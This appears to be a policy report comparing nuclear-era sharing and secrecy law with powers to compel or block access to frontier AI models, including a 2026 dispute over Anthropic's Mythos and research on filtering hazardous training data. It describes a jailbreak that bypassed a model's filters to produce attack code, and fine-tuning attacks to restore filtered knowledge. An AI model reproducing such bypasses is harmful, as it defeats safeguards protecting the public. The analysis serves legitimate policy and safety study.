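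For Australia, the danger of a cut-off is greatest before delivery. American law requires the president to certify to Congress that transferring a submarine won't weaken the United States' own undersea forces, and a president could refuse to certify this. The supplier has less power after delivery because the reactors never need refueling, although the submarines will still need foreign parts and expertise.

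Australia seems to have accepted this dependence with little regret. It has no nuclear power industry and already relied on the United States for its defence. Brazil made the opposite choice. Its navy has worked since the late 1970s on a submarine reactor and the centrifuges to fuel it, so that no foreign government can stop the project. The work has taken decades, and it has given Brazil an enrichment capability that many other countries would prefer it did not have.

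### Denatured fuel

All these designs keep a dangerous machine or process out of the recipient's hands. In 1946, American officials hoped to make the material itself less dangerous. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report after the officials who led the work, proposed that an international authority run every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, including enrichment and plutonium production. The report argued that inspection alone would not be enough, because national rivalry over dangerous plants would overwhelm any inspectors.

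Governments and companies could still do safe work under licence, and "denaturing" expanded the range of work considered safe. It meant mixing the explosive material with another isotope of the same element, which ordinary chemistry can't remove. Denatured fuel would still run a reactor but would not readily make a bomb, so countries could have their own reactors without a stock of bomb material.

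The State Department published the report on March 28, 1946, and some public discussion treated denaturing as a far more complete solution than it was. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, gathered a group of the project's leading scientists. Twelve of them, including Oppenheimer, signed a clarification that the department released on April 9. According to the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), they wrote that the report had never claimed that denaturing alone could provide adequate safety, and that such a claim would be false. For some materials, denaturing would make a weapon much less effective but still possible.

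They also estimated that a country without separation plants would probably need one to three years to build them and undo the denaturing of enough material for a significant number of bombs. A country that already had the plants might need only some months. The value of denaturing therefore depended on knowing whether a country had these plants, so inspection was still needed. A developer that filters hazardous material out of an AI model's training data needs a similar estimate of how quickly somebody could put it back.

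Under the 1946 plan, countries would have depended on the international authority to supply the dangerous materials, so it could have cut them off. The United States presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. The Soviet Union, which was already working on its own bomb, rejected it. Soviet leaders expected the Americans and their allies to dominate the authority, and the plan would have let the United States keep its bombs until the system was working.

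Denaturing has proved more effective for uranium than for plutonium. Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent is in effect denatured, because most of it is uranium-238, and the programme to convert research reactors to low-enriched fuel relies on this. For years many in the nuclear industry assumed that the unwanted isotopes in plutonium from power reactors made it useless for bombs, but in 1977 the US government disclosed that it had successfully tested a bomb made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962.

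## Legal powers to compel the sharing of an AI model

American companies had to share nuclear technology with each other as well as with other countries. When the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the industry to private firms, Congress worried that the few companies already working for the government would patent everything useful and shut out the rest. It also worried that bomb designs would get out. The Act therefore required owners of important civilian patents to license them, and it barred patents on nuclear weapons. The Act is the closest American precedent for a law that requires both sharing and secrecy.

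### The Atomic Energy Act's two halves

A patent publishes the invention it protects, so patenting a bomb would disclose its design. When Congress wrote the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946, some critics wanted a category of permanently secret patents. *Patents and Atomic Energy*, an early commentary, calls the idea absurd because nobody could sensibly litigate a secret patent.

Section 151 of the Atomic Energy Act, now in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, bans patents on inventions useful solely in atomic weapons. Congress revoked existing patents on such inventions and promised their owners compensation. An inventor can still patent something with both civilian and military uses, but the patent gives no rights over its use in atomic weapons. Anyone who makes an invention useful in producing or using nuclear material must report it to the government within 180 days or describe it in a patent application.

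The word "solely" leaves a lot of room for dispute. In the case *In re Brueckner* (1980), the Patent Office had refused a patent on fuel pellets for laser fusion, a possible source of electricity, because researchers had mainly used such pellets to develop weapons.

Section 153 covered civilian patents. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American nuclear programme, could declare a patent "affected with the public interest" after a hearing, and license it to anyone who needed it for authorised nuclear work. A company could also apply for a licence itself if the owner refused reasonable terms, and the Commission then had to hold a hearing within 60 days. The owner received a reasonable royalty, but courts could not stop a licensee from using the invention, according to the U.S. Code.

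President Eisenhower wanted this power to last about five years. Congress extended it four times, and it now covers only patents applied for before September 1, 1979, nearly all of which have expired.

The Commission called section 153 a "reserve power" and had never used it by 1964, according to *Incentives & Awards*, part of a 1976 patent study by the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA). By then two companies had applied for licences, neither over a reactor. One was Hewlett-Packard, which faced an injunction over a radioactive detector for pesticide residues. Its main competitor owned the patent and had rejected an offer of $40 a unit.

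The section went unused largely because the government already owned the patents that mattered. It was paying for nearly all nuclear research. Under section 152, it owned inventions made under its contracts, even contracts on which it spent no money, unless it waived its claim. By 1964 the Commission had about 3,300 patents and had issued more than a thousand free licences, mostly to small companies. Private investors have paid for most frontier AI, so a government owns much less that it could share.

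The Act also had a category of secret information called Restricted Data. It covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of weapons material, and the use of that material to produce energy, except for anything the government has declassified. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret even if a private scientist worked it out without government help. As passed in 1954, the Act had separate offences for communicating, receiving, tampering with and disclosing such data. Over the next two decades the government declassified most information about civilian reactors, which probably did more to promote sharing than section 153.

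### Secrecy orders and other exceptions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies a similar idea to inventions in every field. If a defence agency thinks publishing a patent application would harm national security, the Patent Office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts a year, but the government can renew it indefinitely. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s, many of them on inventions made with government money. Inventors can claim compensation, and the board that handled atomic patents has authority to hear their claims, according to the *Patent Compensation Board Regulations* in the Code of Federal Regulations.

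The Bayh-Dole Act has exceptions too. An agency can deny a contractor ownership of an invention if an intelligence authority finds this necessary to protect its work, or if the invention comes from an Energy Department facility devoted mainly to weapons or naval reactors. The government then owns the invention, so there is no private owner against whom it could use march-in rights.

These laws impose a duty to share the civilian part of a technology and exclude the dangerous part in advance. That works when the two parts are separate inventions, such as a reactor control and a bomb trigger. It is much harder to do with a single set of model weights that can help both a vaccine researcher and someone making a biological weapon.

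### Why patent powers miss the model

Patents protect little of an AI model because progress in AI comes mostly from better data, more computing power and accumulated know-how, which are hard to define in a patent application. Copyright probably doesn't protect the weights either. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that weights come from a mathematical training process, so they lack the human author that copyright requires. Developers therefore rely on trade secrets, which are a broad category. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, suggests that even the fact that a company is pursuing a particular capability could qualify.

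March-in rights cover only patentable inventions made under a federal funding agreement. If a university lab used a federal grant to invent and patent a training method, its funding agency could in principle march in under section 203. A frontier developer's use of government computers might also count as federal support if the agreement paid for research. In either case, the licence would cover the method but not the model's weights.

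Another law, section 1498 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, lets the government and its contractors use any patented invention without permission. The owner can only sue for reasonable compensation. For this reason, the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress in 1959 that the government didn't need section 153 for its own work. Section 1498 has a similar rule for copyright but none for trade secrets. The patent rule would help an agency that needed someone else's patented invention to build its own model.

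Other governments can license a patent under Article 31 of TRIPS, but a patent licence won't give them a copy of a model stored on American computers. A government could make sharing the model a condition of selling AI services to its people, but the developer could leave that market instead. It would probably be less willing to leave a large market like the European Union than a small one like Rwanda.

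Congress once came close to letting the government compel companies to share know-how. In 1970 the Senate passed a clean-air bill that would have let a federal official order a company to license patents, trade secrets and know-how, including manuals, blueprints and specifications, that others needed to meet pollution limits. The recipient could be made to keep the know-how confidential, and the owner could charge a reasonable royalty. After industry lawyers objected, the House and Senate agreed on a version that covered only patents and required a court order. Finnegan (1977), in *The Folly of Compulsory Licensing*, found no evidence that this version had increased licensing. Finnegan was a patent lawyer who opposed forced licences, but the finding seems plausible, because a company that had asked for know-how would probably have had little reason to seek a licence for the patents alone.

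### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is a more promising route because it isn't limited to patents. The president can require a company to accept a defence order and fill it ahead of other customers, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. The act's definition of national defence includes emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, such as power grids.

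In January 2001, the Clinton and Bush administrations used the Act to make gas suppliers keep selling to a California utility that was running out of money. The suppliers would otherwise have cut it off because they doubted it could pay. This is a fairly good precedent for hosted access, because private suppliers had to keep providing a civilian customer with something they already sold, and were still owed the price. A president might similarly order an AI developer to reserve capacity for hospitals or for the companies that defend power grids against hackers.

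In February 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until February 27 to agree, threatening otherwise to invoke the Act or to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would keep it out of defence work. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Claude as indispensable and the second as unsafe to use. Anthropic still refused. The president told agencies to stop using its products, and the department chose the supply-chain label, which Anthropic challenged in court. The department never issued an order under the Act, so no judge ruled on whether it could have.

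Such an order would have faced two difficulties. The regulations for most industrial orders let a company reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage restrictions were such terms. A company can also reject an order for something it does not supply. Most closed developers sell hosted access but not weights, so an order for the weights looks much weaker than an order for the service. A demand to retrain the model without its restrictions would be weaker still, because that version doesn't exist yet. The government could reply that the Act lets it allocate "facilities" as well as goods, and that Claude already ran on classified government networks. That is a serious argument for access on computers the government controls, but a weaker one for a copy that it could pass on to others.

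The Act also lets the government demand information. In October 2023 President Biden used this power in an order requiring developers to report on very large training runs and their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Officials can learn from such reports what a model can do, which they would need to know before ordering anyone to share it, but the reports don't give anyone else access to the model.

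### Competition remedies

Courts can order a company to share after it has broken competition law, as the government's settlement with Bell did in 1956. Such remedies were once common. Finnegan cites a Senate study that counted 107 judgments restricting patent rights in government competition cases between 1941 and 1959. Of 81 defendants that had to license patents for reasonable royalties, 31 granted no licences, and in many of those cases nobody had asked for one. Some of the patents may have been worthless, and competitors may have lacked the know-how or money to use others.

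Section 158 of the Atomic Energy Act, titled *Monopolistic use of patents* in the U.S. Code, still lets a court order a licence when an owner intentionally uses an important nuclear patent to violate competition law. Unlike section 153, it has no expiry date.

Competition remedies can also cover secrets. In September 2025, after finding that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, a federal judge ordered it to give qualified competitors some of its search index and data on how people use its search engine. The judge also ordered Google to supply competitors with search results, which is close to compulsory hosted access. A similar order against an AI developer could cover its model. The judge would again have to decide who qualifies and what recipients may do with the material, much as a supplier does in a nuclear agreement.

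The main obstacle to using antitrust law is that someone must first prove a violation. Having the best model is not a violation, and the Supreme Court warned in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) against making successful companies share with their rivals. Several companies compete at the frontier, so a monopoly would be hard to show. The Google case took nearly five years from complaint to remedy, and the world's best model at the start of such a lawsuit would be badly out of date by the end.

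### Conditions agreed in advance

A government can avoid many of these problems by setting terms for sharing before it provides support. Section 152 of the Atomic Energy Act did this with research contracts. An agency that provides computing time, land or electricity for training could require the developer to offer hosted access to public researchers, or to deposit the weights with a national laboratory. In 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for AI data centres, and it could attach such terms to their use.

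Federal grants often give the government a right to obtain and use data produced with the money. Whether model weights count as data is unsettled, so an agency that wants them should name them explicitly in the agreement. The agreement should also specify who else may receive a copy, to avoid a dispute with the developer after the model exists.

Developers can avoid sharing conditions by declining federal help, as NIH found with its reasonable-price clause. A company with its own data centres and private investors needs that help less than most university laboratories do. Conditions on public computing would probably reach academic and smaller commercial models more easily than the most advanced ones, unless shortages of power or land gave the government more leverage.

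### The Takings Clause

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property of this kind. Musser notes that patents may not be, so the Constitution may protect a developer's trade secrets better than its patents.

Monsanto had submitted confidential research to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to get its pesticides approved. Congress later let the EPA use this research when it considered competitors' products. The Court held that this could be a taking for research submitted while the law had promised secrecy. For research submitted without that promise, Monsanto had no reasonable expectation that the agency would keep it to itself. The law also required competitors that relied on Monsanto's research to offer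 compensation, and an arbitrator set the amount if they couldn't agree.

This is the nearest thing American law has to a compulsory licence for trade secrets, and the Court largely accepted it. The Takings Clause therefore seems to require payment for forced sharing more than it forbids it. A law that provides no compensation is more likely to be struck down. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made tobacco companies' ingredient lists public. One of the two judges in the majority thought that publishing a secret destroys the whole property. The other applied the usual test for regulations, which weighs the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested and the character of the government's action.

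Courts now face the same question about AI. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains personal information or copyrighted material. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law took its trade secrets. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts that such a general summary would reveal trade secrets and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have published theirs. In March 2026, a federal court refused to block the law because xAI had not shown that the summary threatened a trade secret. xAI has appealed.

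A developer would have a far stronger case against a mandate to share weights, since the weights are plainly valuable and secret. The government's position might improve if only a few recipients got them under a duty of confidentiality, because the weights would stay secret. The developer could still argue that the government had taken a copy of its most valuable asset. Hosted access takes less from the developer, especially if users pay for it, but Musser notes that someone who can see a model's inputs and outputs can train a cheaper model to imitate it. A mandate would need to forbid this, and a developer would want a quick way to cut off users who did it.

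The cost of compensation could be the main limit on these powers. Nobody sells copies of a leading model's weights on an open market, so an arbitrator would have few comparable sales on which to base a price. Inventors who claimed compensation for early atomic patents had a similar difficulty. Enrico Fermi jokingly suggested "a penny a neutron" for the basic reactor patent. Four early claims, on inventions behind billions of dollars of government purchases, settled for less than $1 million in total. In 1964, Congressman Craig Hosmer suspected that the government wore inventors down until they accepted too little, but the government's lawyer denied it. An AI company with good lawyers and investors to answer to would probably hold out for much more.

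Lawmakers can reduce the compensation the government would owe for compelled sharing by setting expectations early. Several state laws on AI safety let developers withhold trade secrets from their public reports. Hattingh worries that this will strengthen a later claim that developers reasonably expected secrecy. A licence to operate could instead state from the start that some secrets may have to be shared. Critics of that approach argue that the government can't require a company to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a licence, and Musser treats the question as open.

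### Free speech

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Mark and Scher rely on a 1990s case in which the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export licensing of encryption software. A district court treated his code as speech, but on their reading the appeals court did not extend this to code that only a machine reads. The appeals court's ruling is not binding on any court today. If they are right, a free-speech challenge to an order to share weights, or to a ban on publishing them, would be hard to win.

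Research papers have much stronger protection. An order to keep AI research secret would restrain speech before publication, which courts allow only when the speech threatens direct, immediate and irreparable harm. In 1979, a judge applied this test to Restricted Data and temporarily stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after others published similar information, so no higher court ruled on the "born secret" rule.

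A company ordered to share its model could argue that the government is forcing it to speak, as xAI argued against AB 2013. Courts usually let governments require factual commercial disclosures, and an order to sell an existing service looks more like a regulation of trade than of speech. A developer would have a stronger argument against an order to retrain its model to give answers the developer had chosen to prevent.

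### Which powers could do what

No existing law clearly lets an American president hand a private developer's weights to other companies. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. Congress could pass a law to acquire weights and pay for them, as it did with atomic patents in 1946. The government has already used its powers to block sharing, as in June 2026, when the Commerce Department relied on export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

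| Power | Could it compel hosted access? | Could it compel delivery of weights? |
|---|---|---|
| March-in rights, section 1498, compulsory patent licences | No; they cover patents (and, under section 1498, copyright) | No |
| Defense Production Act | Probably, for defence, emergencies and critical infrastructure | Doubtful, and untested |
| Competition remedies | Yes, after a court finds a violation or the company settles | Possible, but slow |
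| Conditions on public money, land or computing | Yes, if the developer accepts them | Yes, if the contract names the weights |
| A new act of Congress | Yes, with payment where it takes property | Yes, with payment that could be very large |
| Restricted Data, secrecy orders, export controls | No; they can only block | No; they can only block |

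## The 2026 dispute over access to Claude Mythos

The export controls of June 2026 cut off access to Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic thought a general release unsafe. Anthropic had instead offered hosted access to organisations it had checked. No law required it to share the model, so the case doesn't test a sharing mandate, but it shows what can happen when a company chooses who can use a dangerous model and a government can overrule it.

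### The first fifty

The first version, Claude Mythos Preview, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It found another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Such discoveries are as useful to attackers as to defenders.

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave organisations access to the model for defensive use. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others got access because they build or maintain critical software. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme, but a central bank or a hospital seems to have had no published way to apply.

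Anthropic promised partners up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output. Partners were to look for flaws in important systems and share what they learned with each other as far as they could. By early June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

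Anthropic chose partners based on how much damage an attack on their code could do. This let a small programme protect many users, since a flaw fixed in Linux is fixed for everyone who installs the update. But it did not help secure software that a bank or a power company had written for itself.

### Europe asks for access

The Bundesbank, the European Central Bank and the Eurogroup of euro area finance ministers were among those who asked for European access. They argued that defenders without the model would fall behind, because attackers would eventually get similar tools, and by then the organisations in Glasswing would have had months to find and repair their weak points.

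Anthropic's forecasts support them. In June it expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. It also thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations had access to Mythos by then.

Anthropic replied that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release. It added that finding flaws was now faster than verifying, reporting and repairing them, which people still had to do. The lack of safeguards is a good argument against giving the model to everyone, but a much weaker one against giving it to the Bundesbank, which Anthropic could have checked about as easily as it checked JPMorganChase.

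Access also matters commercially. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how AI companies that grant access selectively help decide which defenders get the best tools, whereas advantage in cybersecurity used to come largely from talent, data and infrastructure.

On June 2 Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. No European Union country has that many people, so an institution that protects only its own country would rarely meet this figure, however badly it needed help.

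Anthropic declined to name the new participants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders couldn't check how it had applied its criterion. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were among those with access. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that the EU got its offer after weeks of negotiation and lost it days later. OpenAI also offered the European Commission access.

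### The order of June 12

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the public, with filters that passed questions about hacking or biology to an older model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving any foreign national access to either version. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

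The department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to the legal website Just Security, but applying one to an AI service was new.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule on goods that might be diverted to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

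The department had to stretch both grounds somewhat to justify the order. It treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not one. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using a rule about certain countries' intelligence services to restrict all foreigners worldwide. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. The government has since withdrawn the order, so the court may never have to decide that question.

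The two sides disagree about whether there was an emergency. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's filters (a "jailbreak") and got it to identify several software flaws and write working attack code for one of them. Anthropic checked the report against other models and found that several weaker ones identified the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same attack code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order denied foreigners a capability they could already get by downloading a free model.

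David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave a different account. He said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the jailbreak minor and refused to fix it. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a second worry, that China might gain access to Mythos and train a copy on its outputs. That would have been a much better reason for an urgent order than the Amazon report, but the government has published no evidence that this happened.

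Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk. S&P Global (2026) reports that there was no interagency review and that Kessler said none was required.

### Allies and the way back

Britain had more reason than most countries to expect special treatment, because its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers then lost the model without warning, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The article describes a weekend of lobbying by Keir Starmer's government and quotes a source close to Trump, who told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption. Britain did not get one. Its government denied that Starmer had asked for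 an exemption, according to *US Export Controls Impact on UK Prime Minister's Advocacy* (2026), an article on a small investment website.

More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter asking the government to drop the restrictions, which they said slowed the search for flaws. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned about relying on a single provider.

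On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that more than 100 American institutions qualified. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026).

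Fable 5 remained unavailable, although it was the version with more safeguards. This makes sense if the government trusted a list of known users more than filters. But the list contained only American organisations, so a foreign hospital or water company that Anthropic had already vetted was treated the same as one it had not.

The department lifted the controls on June 30. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) adds that Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

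Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but stops harmless coding requests more often. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 returned first to the approved American organisations, while Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its foreign partners, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

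### Applying for access

Anthropic has since opened Mythos to many more people. In August it began building Mythos 5 into security products that give customers results, such as suggested fixes, without letting them prompt the model directly (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026)).

On October 6 Anthropic replaced the Glasswing invitation with a three-tier application scheme. Its *Cyber Verification Program* explains that individuals, such as independent researchers, can apply for the lowest tier, which covers defensive work, and should hear back in about two days. Only organisations can apply for the two higher tiers, which allow them to practise attacks on systems they have permission to test. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the top tier. Existing Glasswing members move to that tier.

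Applicants now know what evidence to send, which is a large improvement on April. Applicants whom Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days, but the rules describe no appeal to anyone else. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies.

Mythos 5.2, the current version, costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written (Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*). A security scan that reads ten million tokens and writes one million would cost $120, compared with $375 at the April price. Cost is now less of a barrier for small defenders, but they still need someone to check the model's findings and fix the flaws.

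In June Anthropic had to switch off its models for Americans too, because it couldn't tell which users were foreign. It now checks applicants' identity documents or business registration, so it could probably cut off most foreign users of Mythos without cutting off American ones. Another order to block foreign users would then harm the United States much less, and the government might be more willing to issue one.

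### The unpublished framework

An executive order of June 2 asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, and to help it choose "trusted partners" who would get them first. The scheme is voluntary, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The government finished the detailed framework by its August 1 deadline but refused to disclose its contents (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It had still not published the framework by mid-October.

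OpenAI's experience suggests the scheme is not entirely voluntary. On June 26, at the government's request, the company limited its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It got clearance for a broad launch on July 8. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls on Anthropic work as a threat to every other developer. The think tank opposes the administration on most issues, but Kessler made a similar point to Congress, saying companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the executive order's path.

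It is not publicly known how the framework will affect foreign testers. British and American testers both examined Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. Under the framework, the US government may see a model well before anyone abroad does. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the framework leaves open whether it bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's institute would have to wait for American permission or for the public release, when its findings could no longer affect the launch.

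The framework also leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). It relies on developers' cooperation, which the government can't expect from Chinese companies. An American veto can therefore delay foreign access to abilities like Mythos's only until an open model matches them.

### Private choice under a government veto

Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe model. It objected in June that the order did not follow a transparent process based on technical facts, and has since called for rules that apply equally to all leading developers. Members of Congress from both parties questioned Kessler along similar lines, and he answered that more regulation does not necessarily mean more security.

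There are good reasons for the government to use a fast temporary order. Writing a rule takes months, and if a jailbreak did open up dangerous abilities, attackers would have that time to use them. A private letter also avoids advertising the weakness. But these reasons don't explain why the government has kept the general rules secret since August, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst kind of licensing because it is arbitrary and comes after release.

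Anthropic's discretion has a similar defence. In April it had to move quickly, nobody had written criteria for sharing such a model, and it knew better than any regulator what the model could do. It also suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this work. But neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department was obliged to give the Europeans a hearing. Europe's central banks had to ask a foreign company for access as a favour, and when the EU finally got an offer, another government cancelled it within days.

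Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to secure its own AI. Britain already had a £500 million fund for home-grown developers. Brazil's navy built its own centrifuges for similar reasons. A cut-off meant to keep a dangerous ability in few hands may therefore encourage more countries to develop it.

### The seven parts

| Part | April 2026 | December 2026 |
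|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None; Anthropic chose to share | None; applicants can ask, but Anthropic has no duty to agree |
| Beneficiary | About 50 organisations that Anthropic picked | Security professionals who pass Anthropic's checks; life scientists through a separate scheme |
| Thing transferred | Hosted access | Hosted access, or only the results through a security product |
| Price | Up to $100 million in free use, then $25 and $125 per million tokens | $8 and $40 per million tokens |
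| Conditions | Defensive work; share lessons where possible | Security controls, no work for clients without separate approval, and 30 days' data retention by default |
| Enforcement | Anthropic | Anthropic, which reviews top-tier applications with the US government |
| Withdrawal | Anthropic; from June, also the Commerce Department | Anthropic, for breaches of its policies; the Commerce Department, by reimposing export controls |

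## Separating useful from hazardous capability in AI models

Sharing a model like Mythos would be much easier if its developer could remove the dangerous ability and leave the useful one. Developers have tried to do this by changing the training data, the finished model, or the service through which people use it. Changes to the data or the model carry over to every copy of the weights unless someone undoes them. Controls on the service work only while the developer runs the computers.

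### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A model learns most of its facts during pretraining, the first phase of training, in which it processes an enormous amount of text. If that text contains nothing on how to make a virus more dangerous, the model should not learn how to do it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models from scratch, one on ordinary data and others on data without dual-use biology material.

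The filter had two stages. A program checked each document against a list of keywords and kept any with fewer than two of them, about 92 percent of the total. A classifier, a small model trained to sort text into categories, could then judge the rest. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document the keywords had caught, 8 to 9 percent of the total. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

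The researchers then gave the models a multiple-choice exam on knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on this exam, against 25 percent for random guessing, so the researchers removed the easily guessed questions. They also ran a harder form in which the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this form, although they matched the unfiltered model on general knowledge.

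The researchers also tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not weaken the filtering, so a hospital that adapts a shared model to its own records would probably not remove the protection by accident.

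Ten thousand steps took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and anyone able to run the attack could run it for longer. The researchers think the harder part is getting good material to train on. The collection behind their exam cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. As with denatured uranium, the protection is the time and skill needed to undo it. That may stop a lone amateur, but probably not a government with its own biologists.

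Filtering a model's training data does not stop it from using hazardous information it gets elsewhere. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it used the passage well. An AI agent with web search can find such passages itself. The researchers argue that a person with the same search tool could read them too, so the model adds less. This argument is reasonable when the information is a fact that fits in a paragraph, but less so when the model can explain and combine a hundred technical papers.

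The experiment also used small models, each with 6.9 billion weights, about 1/400 as many as the largest open models of 2026. The multiple-choice exam doesn't show whether a model could help someone carry out an attack.

### Hacking skill from ordinary coding

The Chinese company Moonshot tried something similar for hacking in October 2026, before it published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model got steadily better at writing attack code during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in its general data and to security exercises among the thousands of tasks the model practised on. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

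Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model got the source code and a short hint, and had to produce a working attack within three attempts. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had given K3 a similar score, 32 percent, on a different test of attack code.

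The extra training added 57 points, and removing the security material reduced that gain by fewer than ten, leaving about five-sixths of it. This is probably because most of the hazard comes from general skill. To attack a program, a model has to understand unfamiliar code, follow data through it, form a theory about what will break and keep testing until something does. A good programmer does the same when fixing a bug, so a developer that removed these abilities would remove most of what its customers pay for.

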